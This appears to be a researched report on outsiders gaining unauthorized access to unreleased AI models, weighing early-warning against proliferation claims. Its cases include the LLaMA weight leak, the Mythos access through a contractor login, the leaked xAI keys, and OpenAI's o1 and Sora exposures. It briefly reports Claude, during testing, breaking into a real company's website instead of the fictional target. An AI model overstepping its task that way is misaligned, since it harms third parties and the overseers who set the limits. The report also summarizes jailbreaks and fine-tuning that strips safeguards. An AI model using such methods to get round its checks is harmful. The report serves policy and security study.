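# Hobbyists' unauthorized access to unreleased AI models: early warning or proliferation?

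## Who gains unauthorized access, and the two claims made about it

People outside an AI company sometimes gain access to a model that the company has not released to the public. In March 2023, someone posted a download link for Meta's language model LLaMA on the message board 4chan, when Meta was giving the model only to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic thought the model was powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks.

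Many of the people who gain unauthorized access to unreleased AI models are enthusiasts who seek them out and try them from curiosity, for fun or for status, usually in a chat server or a forum. Some observers regard them as unpaid testers whose finds alert a company to a vulnerability before someone malicious exploits it. Others think they open a channel through which dangerous capabilities spread beyond the control of the people responsible for them.

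### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

A language model is essentially a file of learned numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, defines weights in its second key update as the parameters that determine how the model generates its outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples.

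Most users have hosted access, which means the model stays on the company's computers and they send it requests over the internet, without ever handling the weights. A program sends each request to an endpoint, which is an internet address, along with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. A preview endpoint is the address of a model that is not yet public. Because every request passes through the company's computers, the company can log it, block it or close the account.

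To keep a model from giving dangerous help, developers train it to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, in which the same added text works on many different forbidden requests, from non-universal ones, which work on one or a few.

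The biggest difference between hosted access and weights is that a company can patch or withdraw a hosted model after something goes wrong, but can do neither to weights that strangers have copied. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), such weights spread quickly and irreversibly, nobody can monitor their use centrally, and enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. That paper is about weights that companies release on purpose, but leaked weights are no easier to recall.

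*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes part of this. Many companies let customers fine-tune hosted models too, and researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, with as few as ten training examples for less than $0.20. The objection is a good one about safeguards, but it doesn't apply to the problem of recall, because OpenAI could still have closed the account and switched off the altered model.

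The cases can be sorted by what a person has got hold of and whether they had permission to use it.

| | Unauthorized access | Authorized access used against the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloading a leaked weight file | Passing on a file received under an agreement not to share it |
| Hosted access | Guessing the address of a preview endpoint; using a stolen API key | Jailbreaking a public model from one's own account |

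Jailbreaking a public model involves no unauthorized access, because the company willingly gave the user an account and the user breaks only the terms of use. It matters here because the communities that gain unauthorized access also jailbreak public models. The LLaMA file first appeared in 4chan's "AI Chatbot General" thread, where people test how well chatbots play roles, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*. In the comments on an article about stolen keys at the security news site Krebs on Security (2024), readers said people also use that thread to discuss jailbreaks and share stolen access. Anonymous comments are weak evidence by themselves, but these fit the article, in which thieves used jailbreaks and a stolen key together.

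### The people and their motives

The evidence about these people comes from interviews, forum posts, one survey and a few press and court cases, and it is much better for some groups than for others.

Leak hunters are the least documented group. The Mythos users talked in a private channel on the chat service Discord. The Next Web described the channel as dedicated to gathering intelligence on unreleased models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites Bloomberg's source as saying that they used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. That sounds more like curiosity or collecting than profit, but the account comes from one unnamed person.

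Role-players want a partner for fiction, often sexual fiction, that hosted models refuse to write. The security firm Permiso observed some of them in 2024, when it deliberately published one of its own Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys and logged what happened. Within minutes, someone took the key and connected it to a sex-chat service. Over two days, the service made more than 75,000 successful requests and ran up most of a $3,500 bill. Much of the chat was harmless, according to Permiso, but some of it involved child sexual abuse. The role-players were customers of the person who stole the key, and they may not have known whose account they were using.

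People who run models at home have different reasons. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, analyzed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA. Members wanted privacy, a model that would not change without notice, and room to experiment cheaply. One calculated that a large batch job had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted provider. Many also resented safety filters and liked "uncensored" versions. They gave little weight to the risk of misuse, but they did not obviously want stolen models. Some worried that regulation would push models off trusted sites and into a black market, and one distinguished sharply between code from a known source and "a random torrent".

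Jailbreakers are the best-studied group. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out, including professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun. Others mentioned curiosity, worry about harm, attention on social media, or the hope of getting hired. All of them described their intentions as harmless, but the researchers recruited people who shared their work openly, so the sample may not represent jailbreakers who keep theirs private.

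Many non-specialists also try to get around chatbots' refusals. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. Just over a quarter had tried to get an answer the chatbot had refused to give, and they cited entertainment, testing the limits and wanting the information about equally often. Most of these people would not call themselves jailbreakers, and the survey does not connect them with leaked models.

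Security researchers do much the same things as the hobbyists, but for a living, and their job includes reporting what they find. The two groups are not sharply distinct. One professional interviewed by Inie and colleagues admitted that the team had set aside its academic framework and started doing what Twitter users had been doing for six months.

Criminals also gain unauthorized access. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network, which the company calls Storm-2139, whose members took customers' keys to AI services from public sources, altered those services, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Some members built the tools, others supplied them at various prices, and the rest were end users. The operation involved both stolen access and a bypass of safeguards, and its end users wanted something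 similar to what many role-players want.

### The early-warning claim

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, as saying that if some random Discord forum had got in, "it's already been breached by China". The technology blog Daring Fireball asked why anyone should not assume the same of Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence. The reasoning is that the break-in was no harder than a hobbyist could manage, though this does not show that anyone else tried.

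Such an episode can prevent harm only if someone gains access, notices something important, and tells a party that can act, and that party acts in time.

The claim of access is the easiest to check. In the Mythos case, Bloomberg had screenshots and a live demonstration, which is about as good as outside evidence gets. The claim would be weaker if the supposed secret model turned out to be an older one under a new name, or a public chatbot that a user had prompted to misidentify itself.

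It is harder to establish that hobbyists notice things the company does not know. The evidence to look for is a dated statement of such a finding, whether a way past the company's controls or a dangerous behavior in the model. Weeks of use that leave only chat logs would count against the claim. Hobbyists' working habits also weaken it, because most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's answers, which makes a finding hard for others to reproduce.

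A private report to the company supports the early-warning claim, while a find that circulates on a chat server for a month, or that the company learns of from a journalist, counts against it. *PrompTrend* (2025), a study that collected jailbreaks from online communities, found that 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord, and that defenders who watch only formal repositories encounter an attack after the community has already refined it. But a company can also learn of a flaw without a report. In the months after ChatGPT's release, a few heavy users kept public collections of jailbreaks, which model developers used as a resource.

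Acting in time means fixing a flaw before someone exploits it. Permiso's bait key is a useful case because much of what happened is on record. AWS warned the firm that its key was exposed, but the automatic restrictions did not stop the thieves from using Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts AI models. In the days before Krebs on Security published its report, AWS added Bedrock to the services it quarantines when a key leaks. The timing is evidence for the early-warning claim, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The warning came from professionals who had set a trap and who said such attacks had been rising for six months, and AWS maintained that it had spotted the exposure and stopped the abuse itself. The warning made no difference if AWS would have made the same fix that week anyway.

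### The proliferation claim

The opposing claim, which predates Mythos, is that access spreads, safeguards are lost, and someone with harmful intent gains a capability they lacked. After the LLaMA leak, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was still relatively closed to the public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that having more models in circulation increased the chance of someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature in one of them.

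Signs that access has spread include copies on file-sharing networks, keys for sale, and users the original group has never met. Access has not proliferated if it stays with the few people who found it and ends when the company closes the hole. That can happen with a guessed endpoint, but it is hard to see how it could happen with weights once the file is on a public network.

A tester can measure the loss of safeguards by giving the model the same set of forbidden requests before and after and counting the refusals. The evidence for this loss is already strong when people have a model's weights. People have fine-tuned thousands of openly released text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and researchers have undone tamper-resistant training with fewer than 100 examples. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless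 data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

A stolen key to a hosted model does not by itself remove any safeguard. The thief still needs a jailbreak, and the difficulty of finding one varies widely. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, meaning deliberate attacks to find weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak of its defenses. In April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS would also ask whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange or lasts through a long task that the model carries out on its own. A jailbreak that yields one bad answer is poor evidence that the safeguards no longer work.

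The last step, and the one most often assumed, is that someone wants to do harm and the model lets them do something they could not have done with tools already available (its marginal capability). A documented case of both would be strong evidence for the claim. It would count against the claim if a released model or an ordinary web search gave the same help, or if the people with access lacked the skill to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concedes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and attributes the danger to highly motivated malicious actors. Members of r/LocalLLaMA answer that bad actors will exist whatever models are available. That is true, but it rebuts the claim only if those actors could do as much damage without the model, which is the point in dispute. Storm-2139 shows how hard this is to settle. The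 intent and the product are clear enough, but Microsoft's account does not compare the images with those the group's users could have made using freely downloadable tools.

The same unauthorized access can lead to both early warning and proliferation. A jailbreak posted in public reaches the developer's staff and criminals at the same time. The number of people with access also matters. As an invented example, suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting what they find and a 0.1% chance of seriously misusing it. Among five people, the chance of at least one report is about 23%, and the chance of at least one misuse is 0.5%. Among a hundred, the chances are about 99% and 10%. Among five thousand, both are almost certain, but a report already was among a hundred. On these assumptions, widening access adds a good deal of warning at first and mostly risk after that.

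The assumption that members decide independently whether to tell the company is doubtful. Members of one chat server share a view of whether telling is decent or treacherous, and they fear the same consequences. Bloomberg's source on Mythos, for example, asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. If nobody in the group is willing to talk, a larger group provides no more warning.

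## How hobbyists reach models that companies still host

To use a hosted model, an outsider needs its address and, usually, a login or key that the company accepts. Companies protect both before a release, but in the cases that journalists have documented since late 2024, those protections failed in mundane ways. One group used a member's work login. An xAI employee and a US government employee each published a key by mistake. OpenAI briefly left a model open on its own website, and some of the company's testers gave their access away in protest.

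### The Discord group and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attack code. It once combined four browser flaws to break out of the barriers that separate a web page from the rest of the computer, which would typically take an expert months. Anthropic engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and had complete attacks by morning.

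Anthropic wanted defenders to have these abilities before attackers did, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to 12 named launch partners and about 40 other organizations. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that two weeks after the launch, Mozilla said it had used the preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

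The leak hunters on Discord were not part of the program, but they had apparently got in by the end of launch day. According to SiliconANGLE, one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and had credentials for that work. To find the model, the group used data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The data revealed some of Anthropic's past practices, and the group guessed the new model's address from how Anthropic named the addresses of its other models.

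According to SiliconANGLE, the group needed a valid login as well as the model's URL. Some accounts, such as Tech Brew (2026), accurately report that the group guessed the URL and needed no sophisticated exploits, but leave out the login. An address that anyone could use without a login would be a much worse failure. It is unclear from the reporting whether the contractor's job already entitled them to use Mythos. If it did, the contractor shared an account with friends, and a company would fix that by watching its contractors more closely. If it did not, a login meant for other models also worked on Mythos, and a company would fix that by checking, for each model, who may use it.

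David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He is probably right about the number, but the group got in through a contractor that evaluates models, and nothing in the reporting points to an employee of a Glasswing partner. A shorter partner list would therefore not have kept the group out. On June 2, after the leak, Anthropic offered access to 150 more organizations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

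### What Bloomberg saw and what its source said

Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, two weeks after the launch, relying on the screenshots, the live demonstration and its anonymous source's account.

The demonstration is strong evidence that the group could use Mythos that day. It doesn't show how the group had spent the previous two weeks. Screenshots can help with that, but the people who took them also chose which ones to show. The public has only the source's word for the group's motives and habits. Gizmodo (2026) identifies this source as the member with the contractor's access. That person knew the route at first hand and is a good witness to it, but also had a job to lose, and so had every reason to describe the group's activities as harmless.

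The group's activities sounded harmless. Its members built simple websites to test the model, according to The Decoder (2026), and Futurism (2026) reports that they were interested in "playing around" with new models, not wreaking havoc. However, according to SiliconANGLE, they reportedly avoided offensive hacking tasks to evade detection. People who avoid hacking for that reason, rather than because they think it is wrong, may not keep avoiding it once they believe nobody is watching.

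This caution also limits what the group could have contributed as unpaid testers. Anthropic was worried about the model's hacking ability, and people who only ask for websites will learn almost nothing about that. The group's only valuable finding was how to get in. As far as the published accounts show, they told a journalist about it after two weeks and kept using the model.

The source also claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the weakness went beyond one guessable address, and moving Mythos would not have fixed it. This wider claim deserves less confidence, however, because the demonstration showed only Mythos.

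Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used the model. The statement, as quoted by SiliconANGLE and The Next Web, is narrower than Futurism's interpretation that Anthropic had found no evidence of any unauthorized access to Mythos.

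The company's phrase "a report claiming" suggests that it learned of the access from Bloomberg and not from its own logs, although it did not say so. It may have missed two weeks of regular use, even though it can record every request, because evaluators give a model all sorts of tasks, and a few people building small websites from an evaluator's login might look much like an evaluator at work.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Bloomberg reported that the group still had access. As of early December 2026, no end date for that access or outcome of the investigation is publicly known.

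In July, Anthropic described break-ins by its own models rather than by hobbyists. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude got into real systems during security tests by basic means such as weak passwords and endpoints that required no login. In one test, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company, could not reach it, and broke into the website of a real company with the same name.

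Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved Mythos-class models or the related Claude Fable, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. The lack of other cases is weak support for the source's claim that the group did no hacking. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, and a few hobbyists making websites were unlikely to be among them.

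### The two xAI keys

In 2025, two people accidentally published API keys to the models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both did it on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone can copy an API key that a programmer leaves in public code.

The first key belonged to a member of xAI's technical staff, and Krebs on Security (2025) reconstructed what happened. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed keys and sends automatic alerts, warned the employee on March 2. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys later posted about the key on LinkedIn, and GitGuardian's researchers saw the post and investigated. On April 30, 59 days after the first alert, they found the key still valid and wrote to xAI's security team. The team told them to report it through xAI's bug bounty program on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports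 for companies. The code containing the key disappeared from GitHub within a few hours.

GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models. One, grok-2.5V, appeared to be an unreleased version of Grok, and another had "research" in its name. Others seemed to be internal tools, such as tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said some of the models appeared to have had extra training on data from SpaceX or Tesla, two of Musk's other companies.

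Caturegli thought these models might give away details of internal development at Musk's companies, since a model may reveal some of what it learned in training. Nobody suggested that tweet-rejector could help anyone attack a browser, which was the danger with Mythos. Caturegli saw no sign that the key exposed user data or government data. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, went further and said an attacker might alter a model to serve their purposes or plant code in the supply chain. GitGuardian sells protection against leaked keys, and its published findings describe a key that let people query models, which is less access than altering them would require.

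The second key came from outside the company. On July 13, Marko Elez, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting body, uploaded a script containing an xAI key. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* reports that GitGuardian flagged the key, which gave access to at least 52 models and still worked the next day. According to Geek News Central (2025), Caturegli alerted Elez, who took the script down.

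It is less clear how many of those 52 models were unreleased. CPO Magazine describes them as in development, but the newest was grok-4-0709, dated July 9, and the magazine also lists Grok 4 among xAI's existing tools. The first key is a better example of access to unreleased models because some of the models GitGuardian named were evidently not meant for the public.

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
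| Who published it | An xAI employee | A DOGE employee |
| First known alert | March 2, 2025, to the employee | Soon after July 13, 2025, to Elez |
| Last known to work | April 30 | July 14 |
| Models within reach | At least 60 private or fine-tuned | At least 52, not all clearly unreleased |
| xAI's known response | Referred the finders to its bug bounty program; did not answer Krebs on Security | None on record |
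| Date xAI revoked it | Not public | Not public |

Deleting a key from GitHub does not disable it. Anyone who has copied the key can keep using it until the company revokes it on its own computers. The second key kept working after Elez removed the script. The reporting on the first key ends when the code disappears. The periods in the table are therefore minimums.

GitGuardian's alert in March was a very early warning, but it had no effect for two months. It went to the person who had made the mistake, who may never have read it. Action followed within hours once GitGuardian wrote to security staff, although Caturegli's public post may also have helped.

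There is no published evidence that hobbyists used either key. The people known to have found them were security professionals, so these cases show only what an enthusiast could have reached. Other people may also have found the keys, since someone took Permiso's bait key within minutes and the first xAI key was publicly exposed for two months.

### Two short exposures at OpenAI

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview and a "mini" version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. On Friday, November 1, some users found they could reach what looked like the full model by changing one term in ChatGPT's web address. *OpenAI's o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*, from Tom's Guide, reports that this worked for about two hours. OpenAI said it had been preparing limited outside access to o1 and "ran into an issue", which it had since fixed.

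Trying a different web address out of curiosity is very different from borrowing a contractor's login. As far as the reports show, those who only tried other addresses had stolen nothing, and some may not have realized that the model was off limits.

Users learned a fair amount about the model in two hours. It could analyze images. One user had it describe a picture of a SpaceX launch in detail, and another watched it spend nearly two minutes on a visual puzzle. The Decoder reported that, according to users' posts on X, it could take in roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model* that a Reddit user got it to process a data file that had been too large for the preview. This is evidence that users had reached a different model, because the public version could not process the file.

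Fans, and perhaps competitors, learned from the discoveries what the model could do, but OpenAI already knew. OpenAI may have learned from the episode that its website was giving users access to the model, but it did not need a private report to find out because users were posting about it openly on X.

Later that month, on November 26, a group of artists whom OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its unreleased video generator, leaked access to the public. They objected that the company was using them for "art washing" (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*) and that it insisted on approving everything they made. The artists, who called themselves Sora PR Puppets, put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could make clips using the artists' credentials. The page stayed up for about three hours, according to Digital Trends.

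The visitors were ordinary enthusiasts. One of them wrote on X, "It can be shut down anytime, try it now!" They found that Sora could make high-definition clips of up to ten seconds, and a user quoted by Digital Trends thought it looked like an optimized version of the model.

The artists had permission to use Sora but not to share it. Testers had to use the tool responsibly and not disclose confidential details, according to OpenAI's reply in The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). OpenAI could withdraw access at once, but it apparently ended the leak by cutting off every early-access user, including those who had taken no part in the protest.

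The exposure came shortly before OpenAI released Sora to the public in December. Demand was then so high that the company had to stop opening new accounts for a while, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*. Because the release was so close, three hours of public use spread very little beyond what would soon have spread anyway. This was not true of Mythos, which Anthropic was deliberately holding back.

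### Leaks of information about a model

People often say a model has leaked when only information about it has. The best-known recent example also concerns Mythos. In late March 2026, anyone could read nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files without logging in, because the company's web content system made uploaded files public by default. The files included drafts of a blog post announcing the model. Anthropic ended public access to the files after reporters contacted it, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days*.

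*Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) describes two versions of the drafts, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. The drafts described the model as larger and more intelligent than Opus, until then Anthropic's strongest line, and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". They also described it as very expensive to run and outlined a slow release beginning with a small group of customers. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model that it considered a "step change".

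Nobody could use the exposed files to query Mythos, so the exposure could not by itself give anyone a hacking tool. It also could not reveal anything about the model's behavior beyond what Anthropic had already written down. Five days later, a packaging mistake released about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. That was a more substantial loss, but the code did not include the model's weights.

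In April 2026, the menu of OpenAI's programming tool Codex briefly showed some paying users the names of several unreleased models, including GPT-5.5, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). This is a borderline case of access because it is unclear whether anyone could run the models. If no one could, the episode counts only as a leak of information.

Facts about a model can still help people reach it. The group used the Mercor data to work out where Mythos was. The March drafts may have helped less directly, by revealing to leak hunters twelve days ahead that Anthropic had a powerful model it planned to restrict, although no report connects the drafts with the group's guess. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders, much like a hacking contest. On that view, the more a company says about how dangerous its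 secret model is, the more people will want to try it.

### The cases side by side

None of the reports on these cases describes an enthusiast who got in and then told the company privately. The recorded private warnings came from security professionals, and the other companies heard from journalists, public posts or an open letter. All the companies could shut outsiders out of their hosted models. They took between two hours and more than eight weeks to do so, and the delay seems to have depended largely on how soon someone who could act found out.

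| Case | Route in | How long it lasted | Who told the company | What outsiders learned about the model | Could the company withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, November 2024 | A changed web address | About two hours | Nobody on record; users posted on X | It could analyze images and take in longer texts | Yes, and it did the same day |
| OpenAI Sora, November 2024 | Testers shared their access on a public page | About three hours | The testers, in an open letter | Length, resolution and quality of its clips | Yes, apparently by cutting off all testers |
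| First xAI key, March to April 2025 | A key in an employee's public code | At least 59 days | GitGuardian | Names of private models, some apparently trained on SpaceX or Tesla data | Yes, by revoking the key; date not public |
| Second xAI key, July 2025 | A key in a DOGE employee's public code | At least until the next day | Nobody on record; Caturegli alerted Elez | Names and number of models | Yes, by revoking the key; date not public |
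| Mythos drafts, March 2026 (information only) | Files left public by default | Not public | Reporters | Its name, claimed abilities, cost and release plan | It closed the collection, but copies of the drafts reportedly appeared online |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A contractor's login and a guessed address | At least two weeks, by the source's account | Apparently Bloomberg | Very little; the group says it built simple websites | Yes; date not public |

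## How leaked weights are copied and adapted

OpenAI could cut off access by blocking a web address and xAI by revoking a key, but Meta had no way to cut off access to LLaMA once strangers had copies of it. The LLaMA leak, in March 2023, is the best documented of its kind, and enough time has passed to compare what people predicted with what happened.

### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who requested it and accepted a noncommercial license, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model came in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta sent a download link to each applicant it approved.

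On March 3 a torrent of the files appeared on 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so no central site has to host it. CyberScoop reported that someone used Meta's GitHub page to propose adding the torrent link there. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer quoted in The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

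Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who helped spread the files, published an account on GitHub as shawwn. He started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the link that Meta had sent to whoever leaked the model. The link still worked, and he could download the weights from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser told everyone about it, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It then took him 90 minutes to put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model from there.

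OpenAI took two hours to close the route to o1, which ended the episode. Meta reacted just as quickly, but to almost no effect, because other people already had the file.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. If he was right, the leaker had permission to hold the file but not to share it. The enthusiasts spread the file much more widely by copying it and making it easier to get, but they did not break into any system.

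On March 20, an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. That removed a convenient way to find the weights, but the torrent did not depend on GitHub.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They conceded that open models help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and they asked why it had not offered researchers hosted access or a restricted environment on its own computers. They also pointed out that LLaMA had few safeguards. For example, it wrote a note from someone posing as a person's son who needs money, a request that ChatGPT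 refused.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta instead released Llama 2 for anyone to download, followed by Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 in 2024. A spammer who wanted to run a model at home no longer needed the leaked one.

### Predictions and evidence of harm

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers whom The Verge also quoted, responded to such warnings by saying that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but that there seemed to be no documented cases.

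As far as the public record shows, nobody has since traced a spam or phishing campaign to the leaked LLaMA files. Three months after the leak, the senators named only two uses of the model that worried them. People had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford University had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot made from LLaMA, because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca's makers were academics of the kind Meta was approving for access anyway. *Runaway LLaMA* also describes a Discord bot that users prompted into hate speech, but the bot's maker said that his copy of LLaMA was legitimate too.

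The lack of traced cases is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and nobody logs what a model does on a stranger's computer, so even a large campaign could have gone unattributed. Still, LLaMA itself probably did little harm. It was a raw model that continued text rather than answering questions, it took some skill to set up, and Llama 2 replaced it within five months. Ladish may have been wrong about how much this leak would matter, even if the broader prediction about language models and spam was right.

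### From a leaked file to a home computer

In the week of the leak, Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint, because most people's computers could not run the largest version. Hobbyists got around much of this constraint by compressing the weights.

The method, called quantization, stores each parameter less precisely. At 16 bits, a parameter can take 65,536 values. At 4 bits it can take only 16, so the software rounds each one to the nearest value available. The file size in gigabytes is roughly the number of parameters in billions times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight.

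| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7 × 16 ÷ 8 = 14 GB | 7 × 4 ÷ 8 = 3.5 GB |
| 65 billion parameters | 65 × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 GB | 65 × 4 ÷ 8 = 32.5 GB |

Running the model takes somewhat more memory than this, and the rounding loses some quality. But 3.5 GB fits on an ordinary laptop, and 32.5 GB fits on two high-end gaming cards. Di Ferrante's workstation had four 24 GB cards, or 96 GB, which is too little for the largest LLaMA at 16 bits but more than enough at 4. Someone soon ran the 13-billion-parameter version, about 6.5 GB at 4 bits, on a MacBook.

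For several days, people on Twitter agreed that LLaMA's output was poor. Presser traced this to the settings in Meta's code, which made the model choose its words too randomly and did nothing to stop it repeating itself. Once he changed them, he thought the model came close to GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's best-known models. A hobbyist had found something that the model's first users had missed, although it concerned quality rather than danger. Tests in the first days of a leak can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

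People then trained the model further. Presser told The Verge on March 6 that someone would turn LLaMA into a home version of ChatGPT within two years at most. A week later, the Stanford group released Alpaca, which it made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. Fine-tuning of this kind costs little because the expensive training, which teaches the model language and facts, has already been done.

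Hobbyists can also merge models by combining the weights of several into one, often with no new training. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* interleaves layers of Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model that leaked in 2024, with copies of those layers, for a total of 120 layers and 103 billion parameters. Another merge combines Miqu with a model called lzlv. One person who fine-tuned Miqu put the changes in the public domain, separately from the leaked weights.

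Each of these steps produces a new file that works without the old one. If a company got every copy of its original file deleted, the compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and merges would still exist under other names and belong to other people. The company could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

Hobbyists have also started to build archives meant to survive takedowns. Pirate Face offers openly released models as torrents that, according to the site, "can never be taken down". *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only torrent site that gives four times the usual credit for sharing the only existing copy of a model. On November 30 the site listed 33 files, 23 of them models with their refusals removed. All the originals were still freely available on Hugging Face on December 1, so the archive was so far only a precaution,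 but the same system would work for a leaked file.

### Other leaks of weights

In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures. Its image model, which NovelAI had not planned to give away, was soon circulating as a torrent. Hobbyists merged it into many of the anime models they shared afterwards.

Miqu also came from a company that had kept it for customers. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2. Mensch commented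 on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand a takedown there.

Because only a compressed version of Miqu had leaked, someone converted it back to a less compressed format. The conversion could not restore the precision lost in rounding, but it made the model easier to fine-tune and merge, so the compression gave Mistral very little protection.

Other leaks came just before a planned release. NewBeeNLP reports in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* that a user drew attention to a copy of Meta's largest model on 4chan early on July 23, 2024. Meta released the model the same day. The download was about 764 GB, which takes 17 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, so some people who began downloading the leaked copy could have had the official one almost as soon. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model would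 need about 200 GB of memory, so few hobbyists could have run it.

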